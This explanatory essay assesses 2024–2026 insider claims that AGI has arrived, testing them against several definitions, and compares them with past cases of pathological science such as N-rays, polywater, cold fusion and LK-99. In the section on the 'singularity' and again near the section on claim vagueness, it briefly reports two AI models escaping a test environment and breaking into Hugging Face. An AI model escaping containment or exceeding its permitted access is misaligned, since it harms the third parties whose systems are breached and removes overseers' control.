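# Judging insider claims that transformative AI has already arrived

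## What have insiders said has arrived, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, unlike software that can only play chess or read X-rays. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traces the term to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in the early 2000s and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind made AGI its business goal in 2010, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did the same in 2015. Since late 2024, several people in or close to these companies have said that AGI already exists.

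An arrival claim asserts that AGI or some other named threshold has already been reached, whereas a forecast predicts when it will be. Most people who make such claims are insiders, meaning that they have private access to an AI system or a stake in its maker or suppliers. Some insiders have a large stake but little access, such as a chip seller who may see less of the system than a junior engineer does. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Some claims also shift from AGI towards transformative AI, which is AI that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term AGI describes abilities rather than effects, so either could in principle exist without the other.

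Judging an arrival claim has to start with its wording, because insiders have rarely meant the same thing by such claims.

### The claims, from 2024 to 2026

The first clear case came in December 2024, days after OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1, when Vahid Kazemi, a member of its technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI". By this he meant AI that is "better than most humans at most tasks", and he conceded that OpenAI had nothing "better than any human at any task", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*.

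About six weeks after Kazemi's claim, his chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI staff had been posting teasers about newer models, and a writer who goes by Gwern Branwen had speculated that the company was close to AI that could improve itself. On 20 January 2025 Altman replied: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, also cites a blog post from the same month in which Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Kazemi and Altman both had inside access but gave opposite answers. Secret knowledge can hardly explain their disagreement, since Kazemi was talking about a model already on sale to the public. More likely they meant different things by "AGI".

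By late 2025 Altman had changed his answer. On the Big Technology Podcast he said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, and then, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He cited no new test. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, Windows Central quotes him proposing to drop the term AGI and agree on a definition of superintelligence instead. He suggested defining it as a system that does a better job as US president, or as head of a major company or a very large laboratory, than any person could, even with AI's help.

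Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar claim in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a "ridiculous definition perhaps" of AGI, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how far off it was. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. The rest of the exchange, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, narrows the claim considerably. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last, and imagined an agent creating a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents for before the company folds. He called this "possible" but gave no example of it happening. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

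In July the word changed again, to "singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and begins to drive its own progress. Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on an episode of the Relentless podcast that *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) dates to 25 July. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about that incident and other advances. He had been saying so since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

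The claims were most concentrated around GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on one podcast but allowed that it was "sort of" here. He also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) quotes him as saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reports that he thought it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He said that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to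 Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

Three days later, on Sunday 6 September, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang had first posted a version that gave the number of Nvidia chips behind the model as 300,000, then deleted it and changed the number to 100,000.

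### What the speakers saw, and what they made of it

Very little of this is testimony, in the sense of somebody reporting a thing they witnessed and others could not, but insiders have given some testimony on related matters. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman described written instructions that staff had carefully built up over the year to show OpenAI's models how to do things properly. He said a number of them now make performance worse with Astra. He also said that in the last month of a chip-design project, engineers let a model keep optimising without reading what it had done, and later found that it had made a string of improvements from their own list that they would never have got to. Another OpenAI executive, Aidan Clark, told reporters that earlier models had played a significant part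 in supervising Astra's training. None of these reports mentions AGI, but each is plainly true or false, and outsiders could check them if OpenAI opened its records.

The AGI statements are opinions about what to call the evidence, and both Kazemi and Brockman presented them as personal opinions. They can still be useful, because someone who has used a system for months may judge its range better than someone new to it. But that advantage shrinks once a model is on sale, because thousands of people can try it on their own work. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, tried Astra on his. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

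"Welcome to the AGI era" is launch language, and so is most of Huang's post, which also promised 400,000 more GPUs. On the same Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In perhaps the most revealing moment of the briefing, which Siegler (2026) cites from another outlet's report in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term. A more charitable reading is possible, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can test whether it has arrived.

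### Brockman's statement under five definitions

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold in September, as the AGI Society, a research association, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society adds that the field has no generally accepted test. Listeners therefore have to supply their own standard. The plainest reading of Brockman's remarks is that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and whether that is true depends heavily on whose definition they use.

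OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding definition, because the system must work without much supervision and do better than people, not just equal them, across more than half of what the economy pays for. To refute the claim, a tester would draw a representative sample of paid work, weight it by value, give the same jobs to Astra and to the people who normally do them, and show that people still do better on half or more. The charter's wording does not exclude nursing, plumbing or warehouse work, and if the sample includes them, the claim fails because Astra acts only through a computer. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation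 and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold can shift while the machine stays the same. Forlini's launch report also paraphrases the charter as "all" economically valuable work, and a system could pass under "most" and fail under "all" for decades.

The ARC Prize Foundation follows the machine learning researcher François Chollet in defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so what it already knows counts for little. The foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places an AI agent in small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions and records how many actions it needs to work out the rules and the goal. Astra did about as well as people do, though its score depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Brockman announced that the benchmark was "saturated", but the foundation said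 of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

That caution follows from the definition, since success on one family of puzzles shows efficient learning on that family only. Failure would be more informative, because a new kind of task that ordinary people pick up in minutes and Astra does not would cast doubt on the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects such failures. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra cannot. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would also apply the efficiency standard to training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should have read far less than people have, whereas today's models have read most of the internet.

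Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold, and grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and higher levels go up to "Superhuman". According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Morris and colleagues rated the language models of their day as Emerging and found no system that was Competent. If "Astra is AGI" means Emerging AGI, it reports little that is new, since ChatGPT had already reached that level. The claim is serious if it means Competent AGI, and a tester could refute it by showing that typical skilled adults beat Astra on a good part of a broad set of tasks that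 includes learning something new.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most empirically supported model of human cognition, to divide general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. That zero alone limits the total to 90%, so under this definition one missing ability is enough to refute Brockman's claim.

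He would probably contest how the test treats memory. When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, Brockman said that whether memory sits inside the network or in a scratchpad where the model writes notes to itself was a detail, and that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues built their test partly to get past compensatory strategies, and a scratchpad looks a lot like one. A user who only wants the work done might side with Brockman here. Somebody asking whether the machine has the abilities a person has would side with Hendrycks and colleagues, who themselves say that they are measuring human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. (Google DeepMind's newer framework, from March 2026, also has ten faculties, and requires a system to reach at least the human median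 on every one of them.)

Transformative AI, the last of the five, is a different kind of standard. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by its consequences partly to avoid arguments about what a machine must be like inside. Brockman did not claim that Astra met this definition, and Altman came close to denying it, at least for the near term, when he said that AGI had gone by and the world had not changed much. If growth, employment and output per worker stayed on their old paths, that would count against such a claim, but only after a wait, because the steam engine's effects did not show up in a single quarter's figures. A year of unchanged trends after Astra's launch would be evidence against a transformation already under way, but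 it would leave open whether Astra had started one.

### "This model, the last or the next"

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman gave a looser version of his claim. He thought AI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" but was unsure which model would do it: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

Brockman's statement offers three candidates for AGI, which makes it harder to refute than a claim about Astra alone. The chance that at least one of three models is AGI can't be lower than the chance for the most likely one, so the broader claim was safer to make, but it told his listeners less. If Astra fails some test, the next model is still to come. By the time that model arrives, there will be another next model, so the claim can keep shifting to later releases unless somebody wrote down at the start which release was meant.

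A claim can also pool evidence from several systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. AGI Society rightly pointed out that several systems achieving something together doesn't mean Astra can do it alone. This distinction is easy to miss when a claim covers three models, because a success by any one of them seems to support it.

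Brockman also attributed the threshold to "most people" without saying which people or what their threshold is. His briefing remarks are similarly hedged ("not unreasonable to feel", "might be about this model"), and he put off the verdict by inviting everyone to look back in a couple of years.

Altman's use of "singularity" is just as loose. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word in 2005, meant an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman has described a gradual change during which daily life goes on as normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the change is gradual, each new capability can pass for another sign that the singularity has come. It's hard to think of a capability that would suggest it hasn't. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in the same article, proposed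 a stricter condition, which is that the AI must set its own goals and sustain itself. He judged that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

None of this shows that Brockman was being evasive. If abilities grow smoothly and people draw the line in different places, an honest observer would say "somewhere around here". He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single point that everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". His claim can also be tested, because he is predicting people's opinions, which a pollster could check. He will have been wrong if the model after Astra has been out for a year and most people who use such systems still say that none of them is AGI. For this test, he would only have to agree now which model counts as the next one.

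### The exchange in *Nature*

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen also argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Unlike Brockman, they spelled out their premises.

The four scholars began from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and dropped requirements that they thought people impose only on machines. According to Erika Johnson, who summarised the comment for the University of California, general intelligence need not be perfect or cover every task, since no person meets either standard. It also need not work the way a brain works or exceed human ability. The scholars based their judgement on accumulating evidence, which they sorted into tiers. The lowest is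 ordinary conversation, for which they could point to a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Above that are revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They argued that language models had met the first two tiers, and that we credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence.

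Much of the comment answers objections. It compares models making things up to people having false memories, and it answers the objection that models have no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It also argues that a system can be intelligent even if it acts only when asked, as the Oracle of Delphi did. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collected responses from philosophers, several of whom found these answers too quick. Daniel Story found the reply about bodies awkward because the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses one of those things as anthropocentric.

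Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. One of its two main arguments is historical. Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 tied intelligence to achieving goals across a wide range of environments, and early AGI researchers meant robust competence in situations nobody had prepared the system for. The paper argues that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by lowering this standard, because benchmarks test known tasks under controlled conditions and developers can train towards them. But Musser finds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, because early language models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however clumsily. They separated generality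 from level of ability, much as the DeepMind ladder does.

The other argument is that success at a task doesn't prove a general ability. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that they had a general capacity for abstraction. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models asked to rate the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts as human judges while relying on different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

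Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, put the general point more starkly in the Daily Nous discussion. A look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any typed test and would understand nothing. The usual response is that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks that misses his conceptual point. The point seems right, but it matters less for judging an arrival claim, because a real model is far too small to store every answer and must be doing something other than look-up when it solves problems that are new to it. The news-source experiment is the more useful objection because it predicts where a model that looks competent in tests will go wrong outside them.

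Parts of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues now look dated. They discounted AI's results in mathematics because the problems were often obscure and the proofs recombined known techniques, but Navier–Stokes is a well-known problem. Their economic evidence dates from 2023 to 2025. Their remark that models depend on people to set tasks and check results has held up better. In August 2026 Axios reported that humans still choose the research goals and validate the results inside the laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer one explanation of why neither side can defeat the other. They reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI advances until it passes the human level. If machines are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns no person shows, then Chen and colleagues can keep citing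 the strengths and Marcus the weaknesses.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, think the argument is about the wrong question. They published "AGI is not a milestone" on 1 May 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 had revived talk that AGI was here (Machine Learning Times repost, 2025). In the essay's subtitle, as it appears in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They call treating AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI "seductive but misguided".

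They argue, in the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, that AGI is neither a clear nor an actionable threshold, and that the effects that matter come from diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into use. A company that buys access to a very capable model still has to redesign its work around it, and its staff have to learn when to trust the results. These steps take years and do not start on the day somebody declares AGI. If that is right, an arrival claim could be true under Hendrycks's or DeepMind's definition and still be of almost no use to an employer or a minister deciding what to do next. Altman's remark about AGI whooshing by fits this argument rather well.

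The argument is weakest where AI does not need to diffuse. A laboratory that uses its models to build better models does not have to wait for outside customers, and it can reorganise in weeks. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable successors with minimal human guidance, would have consequences even if other businesses had not adopted AI. The industry had not reached that threshold by August 2026. Narrower thresholds can also be grounds for action. OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI before slowing its release for extra safety testing, because it had found that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

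## How did competent scientists come to report effects that did not exist?

The people who said between 2024 and 2026 that AGI had arrived know their field well, and most of them probably believed what they said. Their expertise and sincerity are some evidence for the claim, but the history of science suggests they are weaker evidence than one might think. Respected physicists and chemists have announced a new kind of radiation, a new form of water and a new source of energy that did not exist, and other laboratories reported confirming all three.

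Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, called such episodes pathological science. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a talk he gave in December 1953, describes honest researchers who fool themselves, either through wishful thinking or because the effect they are looking for is so faint that they can't tell whether they see it. This differs from fraud, such as that of Jan Hendrik Schön, a Bell Labs physicist. An inquiry found in 2002 that he had fabricated data behind his celebrated results on organic transistors and superconductors. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, considers fraud rare and attributes most scientific errors to self-delusion and the sloppiness that comes with it.

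### N-rays, 1903–1904

René Blondlot of the University of Nancy was one of the best-known physicists in France. In early 1903 he announced a new radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays had been discovered only a few years earlier, and physicists had found several other kinds of radiation since, so another was easy to believe in. According to Blondlot, N-rays came from hot filaments and many other sources, passed through aluminium but not iron, and slightly brightened any faint light they fell on. To detect them, an observer sat in a dark room until his eyes adjusted, then judged whether a weak spark or a dimly glowing screen had become brighter. Blondlot warned that this took skill and that observers should not look straight at the screen.

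Hines (1996) reports in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers had confirmed the rays within a year, and MIT Libraries (2011) puts the total at nearly 300 articles by 1906. But many skilled physicists, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, tried the experiments and saw nothing.

Robert Wood, an optics specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went to Nancy in September 1904 to see for himself. Hines reprints the letter he then sent to *Nature*. His hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim whenever a hand blocked the rays. When Wood saw no change, they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he offered to move his own hand in and out of the path while they called out the changes. They never got it right, and reported the screen going bright and dark while his hand was still.

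The next experiment used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter located its peaks to within a tenth of a millimetre, which was odd because the rays had come through a slit about 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenter kept finding the peaks in the same places. Wood then asked which way round he had put the prism, and his hosts were wrong all three times, which they blamed on fatigue. Someone guessing would do that badly one time in eight, so this alone doesn't prove much, but someone who could see the rays should have been right every time. Finally, Wood secretly replaced a steel file, which was supposed to give off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same shape, and the experimenter's colleague's eyesight improved just as much.

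Blondlot's side also had photographs, but the operator's expectations could have affected those too. Wood watched him build up two images in alternating five-second exposures, one with the rays and one without, moving the plate by hand. The operator knew which image was which, so he could have given one of them a fraction of a second longer every time without noticing. The spark also varied in brightness by about a quarter.

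*Nature* printed Wood's letter on 29 September 1904, about a year and a half after Blondlot announced N-rays. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* recounts that within months hardly anyone believed in N-rays, though Blondlot worked on them for years. Wood had ended his letter by proposing a test in which someone would take a dozen photographs through two sealed screens without knowing which screen was transparent to the rays. The chemist Irving Klotz reported in *Scientific American* in 1980 that a French journal proposed a similar test to Blondlot in 1906 and that he turned it down.

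### Polywater, 1962–1973

N-rays depended on the human eye, and nobody saw anything real. With polywater, the observers measured something that was really there and misidentified it.

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes. After some weeks the liquid separated into two parts, the lower one denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who ran a leading institute in Moscow, took over the work. His group found that the denser liquid was thick, froze far below 0°C and boiled far above 100°C. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he came to believe that it was the most stable form of water. If he was right, ordinary water that touched it should eventually have turned into it.

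Deryagin spoke about it in England in 1966 and attracted almost no interest, except from Brian Pethica, who directed a Unilever laboratory. Pethica's group followed Deryagin's instructions, got the same liquid after three years of work and reported it in *Nature*. They suspected that silicates had leached out of the glass but had too little liquid to check. In June 1969, Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland and his colleagues published the liquid's infrared spectrum in *Science*. Each substance absorbs infrared light in its own pattern, and this one matched that of no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had joined up in a honeycomb, and named the liquid polywater. Lippincott was an expert in infrared spectroscopy and had built one of the two best spectrometers in the country.

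Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 20 publications on polywater in 1968, 55 in 1969 and 132 in 1970. The Pentagon paid for polywater research to get ahead of the Soviet Union. One physicist warned in *Nature* that polywater was the most dangerous material on earth because it might turn the oceans into polywater.

Denis Rousseau, who wrote the 1992 case studies, was then a young researcher in California, where he and his supervisor wondered whether polywater might prolong life. When they pointed a laser at a sample, it turned to black char, which water can't do. After he moved to Bell Labs, chemists there helped him find that his samples were up to 60% sodium, with a good deal of chlorine and sulphate. Polywater's supporters accepted that his samples were dirty but said theirs were clean. Deryagin had already given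 the same answer in Moscow. When a colleague there found fatty substances in 25 of Deryagin's samples, in amounts comparable to the polywater itself, Deryagin replied that only those 25 were contaminated.

So Rousseau needed an experiment that did not depend on whose samples were cleaner. He made polywater from heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of the ordinary kind. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so if polywater's spectrum came from hydrogen and oxygen, it had to shift. It did not. Then he played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt and put the sweat in the spectrometer. Its spectrum looked strikingly like polywater's. He concluded that organic matter from people in the laboratory had settled inside the freshly drawn tubes.

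*Science* published this in January 1971. Rousseau recalls that nearly all research then stopped, but Ackermann still counted 129 publications in 1971 and 56 in 1972. Some of these papers must have already been on their way to print, and his counts include critics as well as supporters. Lippincott and his colleague Robert Stromberg had trouble repeating their own result and had begun to doubt it by April 1970. Deryagin did not agree that impurities explained everything until 1973, as Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported.

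This case shows why counting confirmations can mislead. Pethica's team and Lippincott's were careful, well equipped and independent of the Moscow group, and both reproduced the liquid. But they followed the same recipe, so they made the same contaminated water. Their agreement was good evidence that the liquid had odd properties, but it showed hardly anything about what the liquid was.

### Cold fusion, from 1989

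On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun, but nuclei repel each other, so it normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann passed a current through heavy water between a platinum and a palladium electrode. Palladium soaks up deuterium, the form of hydrogen in heavy water, and they thought the deuterium nuclei would crowd together in the metal until they fused. They reported that, in the best case, the heat released was four and a half times the energy they had put in.

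Pons and Fleischmann had a rival, Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, who was running a similar experiment and looking for neutrons, which fusion should also produce. The two groups agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. Rousseau writes that Pons and Fleischmann instead sent theirs to another journal on 11 March and called the press conference for 23 March. Their paper came out so fast that two pages of corrections followed, including the name of a co-author they had left out.

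Nuclear physicists soon pointed out that fusion producing that much heat should have released about 100 trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill everyone in the room. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billionth of that, and explained the gap by suggesting that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. Even those neutrons were doubtful, because the two chemists had inferred them from a peak in a gamma-ray spectrum that was at the wrong energy and only half as wide as the narrowest line their detector could resolve.

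Several universities reported successes at first. Texas A&M measured excess heat and Georgia Tech detected neutrons, but Texas A&M withdrew its result after finding bad wiring, and Georgia Tech did the same after finding that its detector reacted to warmth, according to EE Power's *Amid Skepticism, Cold Fusion Experiments Heat Up Again*. Stanford's small excess of heat had ordinary chemical explanations. Others could not tell whether they were doing the experiment properly, because Pons and Fleischmann had revealed so little about their method that anyone repeating it had to guess, according to Ball's *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* Michael Salamon and a large team of physicists spent more than five weeks in Pons's own laboratory and found no fusion products, whether or not the cells were producing heat. Pons replied that perhaps they should have searched harder. The best remaining evidence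 had been tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion can also produce, but by June 1990 investigators had shown that it was already in the palladium.

Pons and his colleagues could have run an obvious control from the start, a cell filled with ordinary water, which should not have shown the effect if deuterium was fusing. In Rousseau's account, they examined only cells with heavy water.

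Most scientists gave up on cold fusion within months, but some never did. Ackermann counted 320 publications on it in 1990 and still found 20 in 2001. In 2015 Google began funding about 30 researchers, with $10 million, to re-examine cold fusion in case the rejection had been too hasty. The researchers heated 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen, which an Italian group had said would give off extra heat, and found no extra heat. They also repeated a Los Alamos experiment that had reported tritium, and saw no increase. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect".

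The Google-funded team had a reason for not declaring the matter closed. Supporters say that fusion starts only when the palladium holds at least 0.875 deuterium atoms for each metal atom, and the team exceeded that level only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). Believers can therefore still say, correctly, that nobody has tested the right conditions thoroughly, but this gives no positive reason to expect fusion there. In a later *Nature* paper, the same group loaded palladium with deuterium and fired a beam of deuterium at it, which raised the rate of fusion by 15%. Ball points out that the beam was causing fusion anyway, and that the result does not support the 1989 claim.

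### LK-99, 2023

On 22 July 2023, researchers linked to the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a small company in Seoul, posted two papers online about a material they called LK-99. They said it was a superconductor, which carries electricity without resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Every known superconductor needs either cold or enormous pressure, so this would have transformed power grids and electronics. The papers showed the material's resistance dropping sharply near 105°C, and a video showed a piece of it hovering over a magnet with one edge still touching. Sukbae Lee, one of the researchers, told a Korean news agency that a colleague had posted one of the papers without permission.

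The papers included the whole recipe, which called for common chemicals and a few days in a furnace. Dozens of laboratories and some amateurs tried it, and many posted their results within days. Most groups found no sign of superconductivity, but a few results were encouraging. Researchers at one Chinese university filmed a speck that seemed to levitate, those at another reported zero resistance, though only at about −163°C, and a theorist in California calculated that the material's electrons might behave in a way associated with superconductivity.

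The explanation was again an impurity, copper sulphide, which the recipe also produces. Copper sulphide changes its structure at about 104°C, and its resistance drops when it does. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised that temperature in the Korean data. Physicists in Beijing measured the drop in copper sulphide and in LK-99 samples that contained it. Another Chinese group showed that ordinary magnetism could account for the half-hovering. In mid-August a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals without copper sulphide, and these hardly conducted electricity.

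The LK-99 episode took less than four weeks. Luck helped, since the experiment was cheap and the impurity had a recognisable signature. But the contrast with cold fusion comes mostly from how much the claimants disclosed. Anyone could make LK-99 from the published recipe and then remove the impurity suspected of causing the effect, whereas in 1989 a failed replication left open whether the replicators had done what Pons and Fleischmann did.

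### A wrong result, well handled: OPERA

Over three years, a large physics collaboration called OPERA recorded some 16,000 neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, arriving at its detector under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy from the CERN laboratory 730 kilometres away. In 2011 it reported that they seemed to have made the trip about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would, which is impossible according to relativity.

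The physicists spent months looking for a mistake and found none, so they presented the measurement at CERN on 23 September 2011. They declined to offer a theory and asked other scientists to examine the result. Some team members thought even this was premature and kept their names off the paper. Critics suspected that the long pulses in which CERN sent the particles had blurred the timing, so CERN sent much shorter ones that autumn. The twenty neutrinos detected in that test also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

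The repeat had ruled out the pulses as the source of the error but relied on the same clock. In early 2012 the team found that an optical fibre bringing the GPS time signal to that clock was not properly plugged in. The signal arrived late, so the clock ran behind and recorded too early a time for each neutrino. A smaller fault in an oscillator partly offset this error. To find out how long the fibre had been loose, the physicists compared the times at which OPERA and a neighbouring detector had recorded the same cosmic-ray particles, and found that the two clocks had disagreed since 2008. In March another experiment in the same mountain, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that their speed matched that of light within the margin of error. OPERA had corrected its result by June, nine months after announcing it.

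OPERA had reported a measurement it could not explain, whereas Pons and Fleischmann had claimed fusion. Its physicists published enough detail for others to challenge the result, and found the fault themselves. Even so, the collaboration's two leaders resigned over the episode in March 2012, after colleagues held a vote of no confidence.

### Langmuir's six symptoms

Langmuir based his list of symptoms on three cases: N-rays, mitogenetic rays (which growing onion roots supposedly gave off), and an experiment he had seen himself at Columbia University. The symptoms fit the later cases unevenly.

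| Symptom | N-rays | Polywater | Cold fusion | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it | Yes: ten bricks that had stored the rays worked no better than one | Unclear: nobody had a cause to strengthen | Partly: heat was erratic and did not match the neutrons | No |
| The effect stays close to the limit of detection | Yes: slight changes in a dim light | Partly: the properties were plain, but samples were tiny | Partly: the claimed heat was large, the neutrons near background | No: a sharp drop in resistance and visible hovering |
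| Claims of great accuracy | Yes: a tenth of a millimetre | No | No | No |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Yes: rays with laws of their own | Yes: a water more stable than water | Yes: an unknown nuclear process | Hardly: no known law forbids it |
| Excuses made up on the spot | Yes: weak eyes, fatigue | Yes: only other people's samples were dirty | Yes: electrodes, impurities, current | Some: supporters blamed badly made samples |
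| Supporters rise to about half, then fade away | Yes | Roughly | Roughly, but a small group remains | No: they never came near half |

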